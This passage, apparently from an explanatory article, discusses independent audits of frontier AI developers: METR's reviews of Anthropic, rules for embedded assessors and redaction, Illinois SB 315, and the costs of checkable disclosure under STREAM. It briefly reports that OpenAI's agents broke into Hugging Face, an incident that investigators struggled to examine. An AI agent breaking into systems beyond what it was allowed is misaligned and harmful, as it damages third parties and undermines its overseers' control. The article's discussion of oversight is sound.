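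Under this proposal, the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Its board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full audit report, while the public would get a summary or redacted version. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to rely less on payment from the companies they audit. METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, only free use of its models, but even an unpaid assessor needs the company's goodwill to get access again.

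Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, give more detailed terms for assessors who work inside a company with access similar to employees'. They recommend detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer would see each report first and could redact narrowly defined sensitive information, but couldn't remove a finding just because it was embarrassing. The assessors would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it planned to adopt.

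METR's October review fell well short of these terms because Anthropic could have blocked its publication. The November terms were closer, since METR could disclose the redactions and whether they mattered, but the right to redact any non-public information was still broad.

The right to publish is also of little use to reviewers who don't have enough access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't question the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

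The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded assessors. Illinois law SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. The legal duty seems more likely to last than the promises, because a developer can interpret its own promise in its favor, as the arguments over voluntary commitments have shown.

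### What checkable disclosure costs

The risk of revealing dangerous details is probably the easiest drawback of disclosure to control. Under STREAM, a developer can black out part of a sample question or give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute. That body then confirms in the report what it has seen. Readers have to trust it, but it has less reason than the developer to overlook a problem.

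Trade secrets are harder to handle. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a safety argument as well as a commercial one, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could leave less time to prepare for dangerous models. The public can't tell which motive explains a particular redaction. A regulator with the full text could judge whether the company had hidden something merely because it was embarrassing.

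Writing a detailed report needn't take long. McCaslin and colleagues found that developers could meet many of their criteria in a few sentences, using information they should already have. Marking a report takes more work. For most tests, two of the three markers on Reed and colleagues' team marked the report separately, then all three met to settle disagreements. A conference couldn't mark 24,000 papers this way, but it could mark the small share that describe an openly dangerous capability.

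Checkable disclosure may also lead authors to report whatever is easiest to check. Apple's takeover figures for its automated cars improved mostly because the company narrowed its definition of a takeover. A developer that expects critics to mark it against STREAM might likewise perfect its benchmark reports and put less effort into uplift trials, which measure how much better people do a task with a model's help. These trials come closer to showing whether a model would help an attacker, but the current version of STREAM doesn't cover them. Nobody seems to have shown that developers are doing this, though it would be a sensible response to the incentive.

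Some harms are also hard to measure. A researcher may rightly worry that a new method will make surveillance cheaper, without being able to quantify or prove it. If conferences accepted only checkable claims, such warnings would disappear. Conferences could instead keep a free-text section for possible harms and ask for one checkable sentence about mitigation. If the voice-cloning team wrote that it had not released its trained model, a reviewer could search the usual download sites for it in five minutes.
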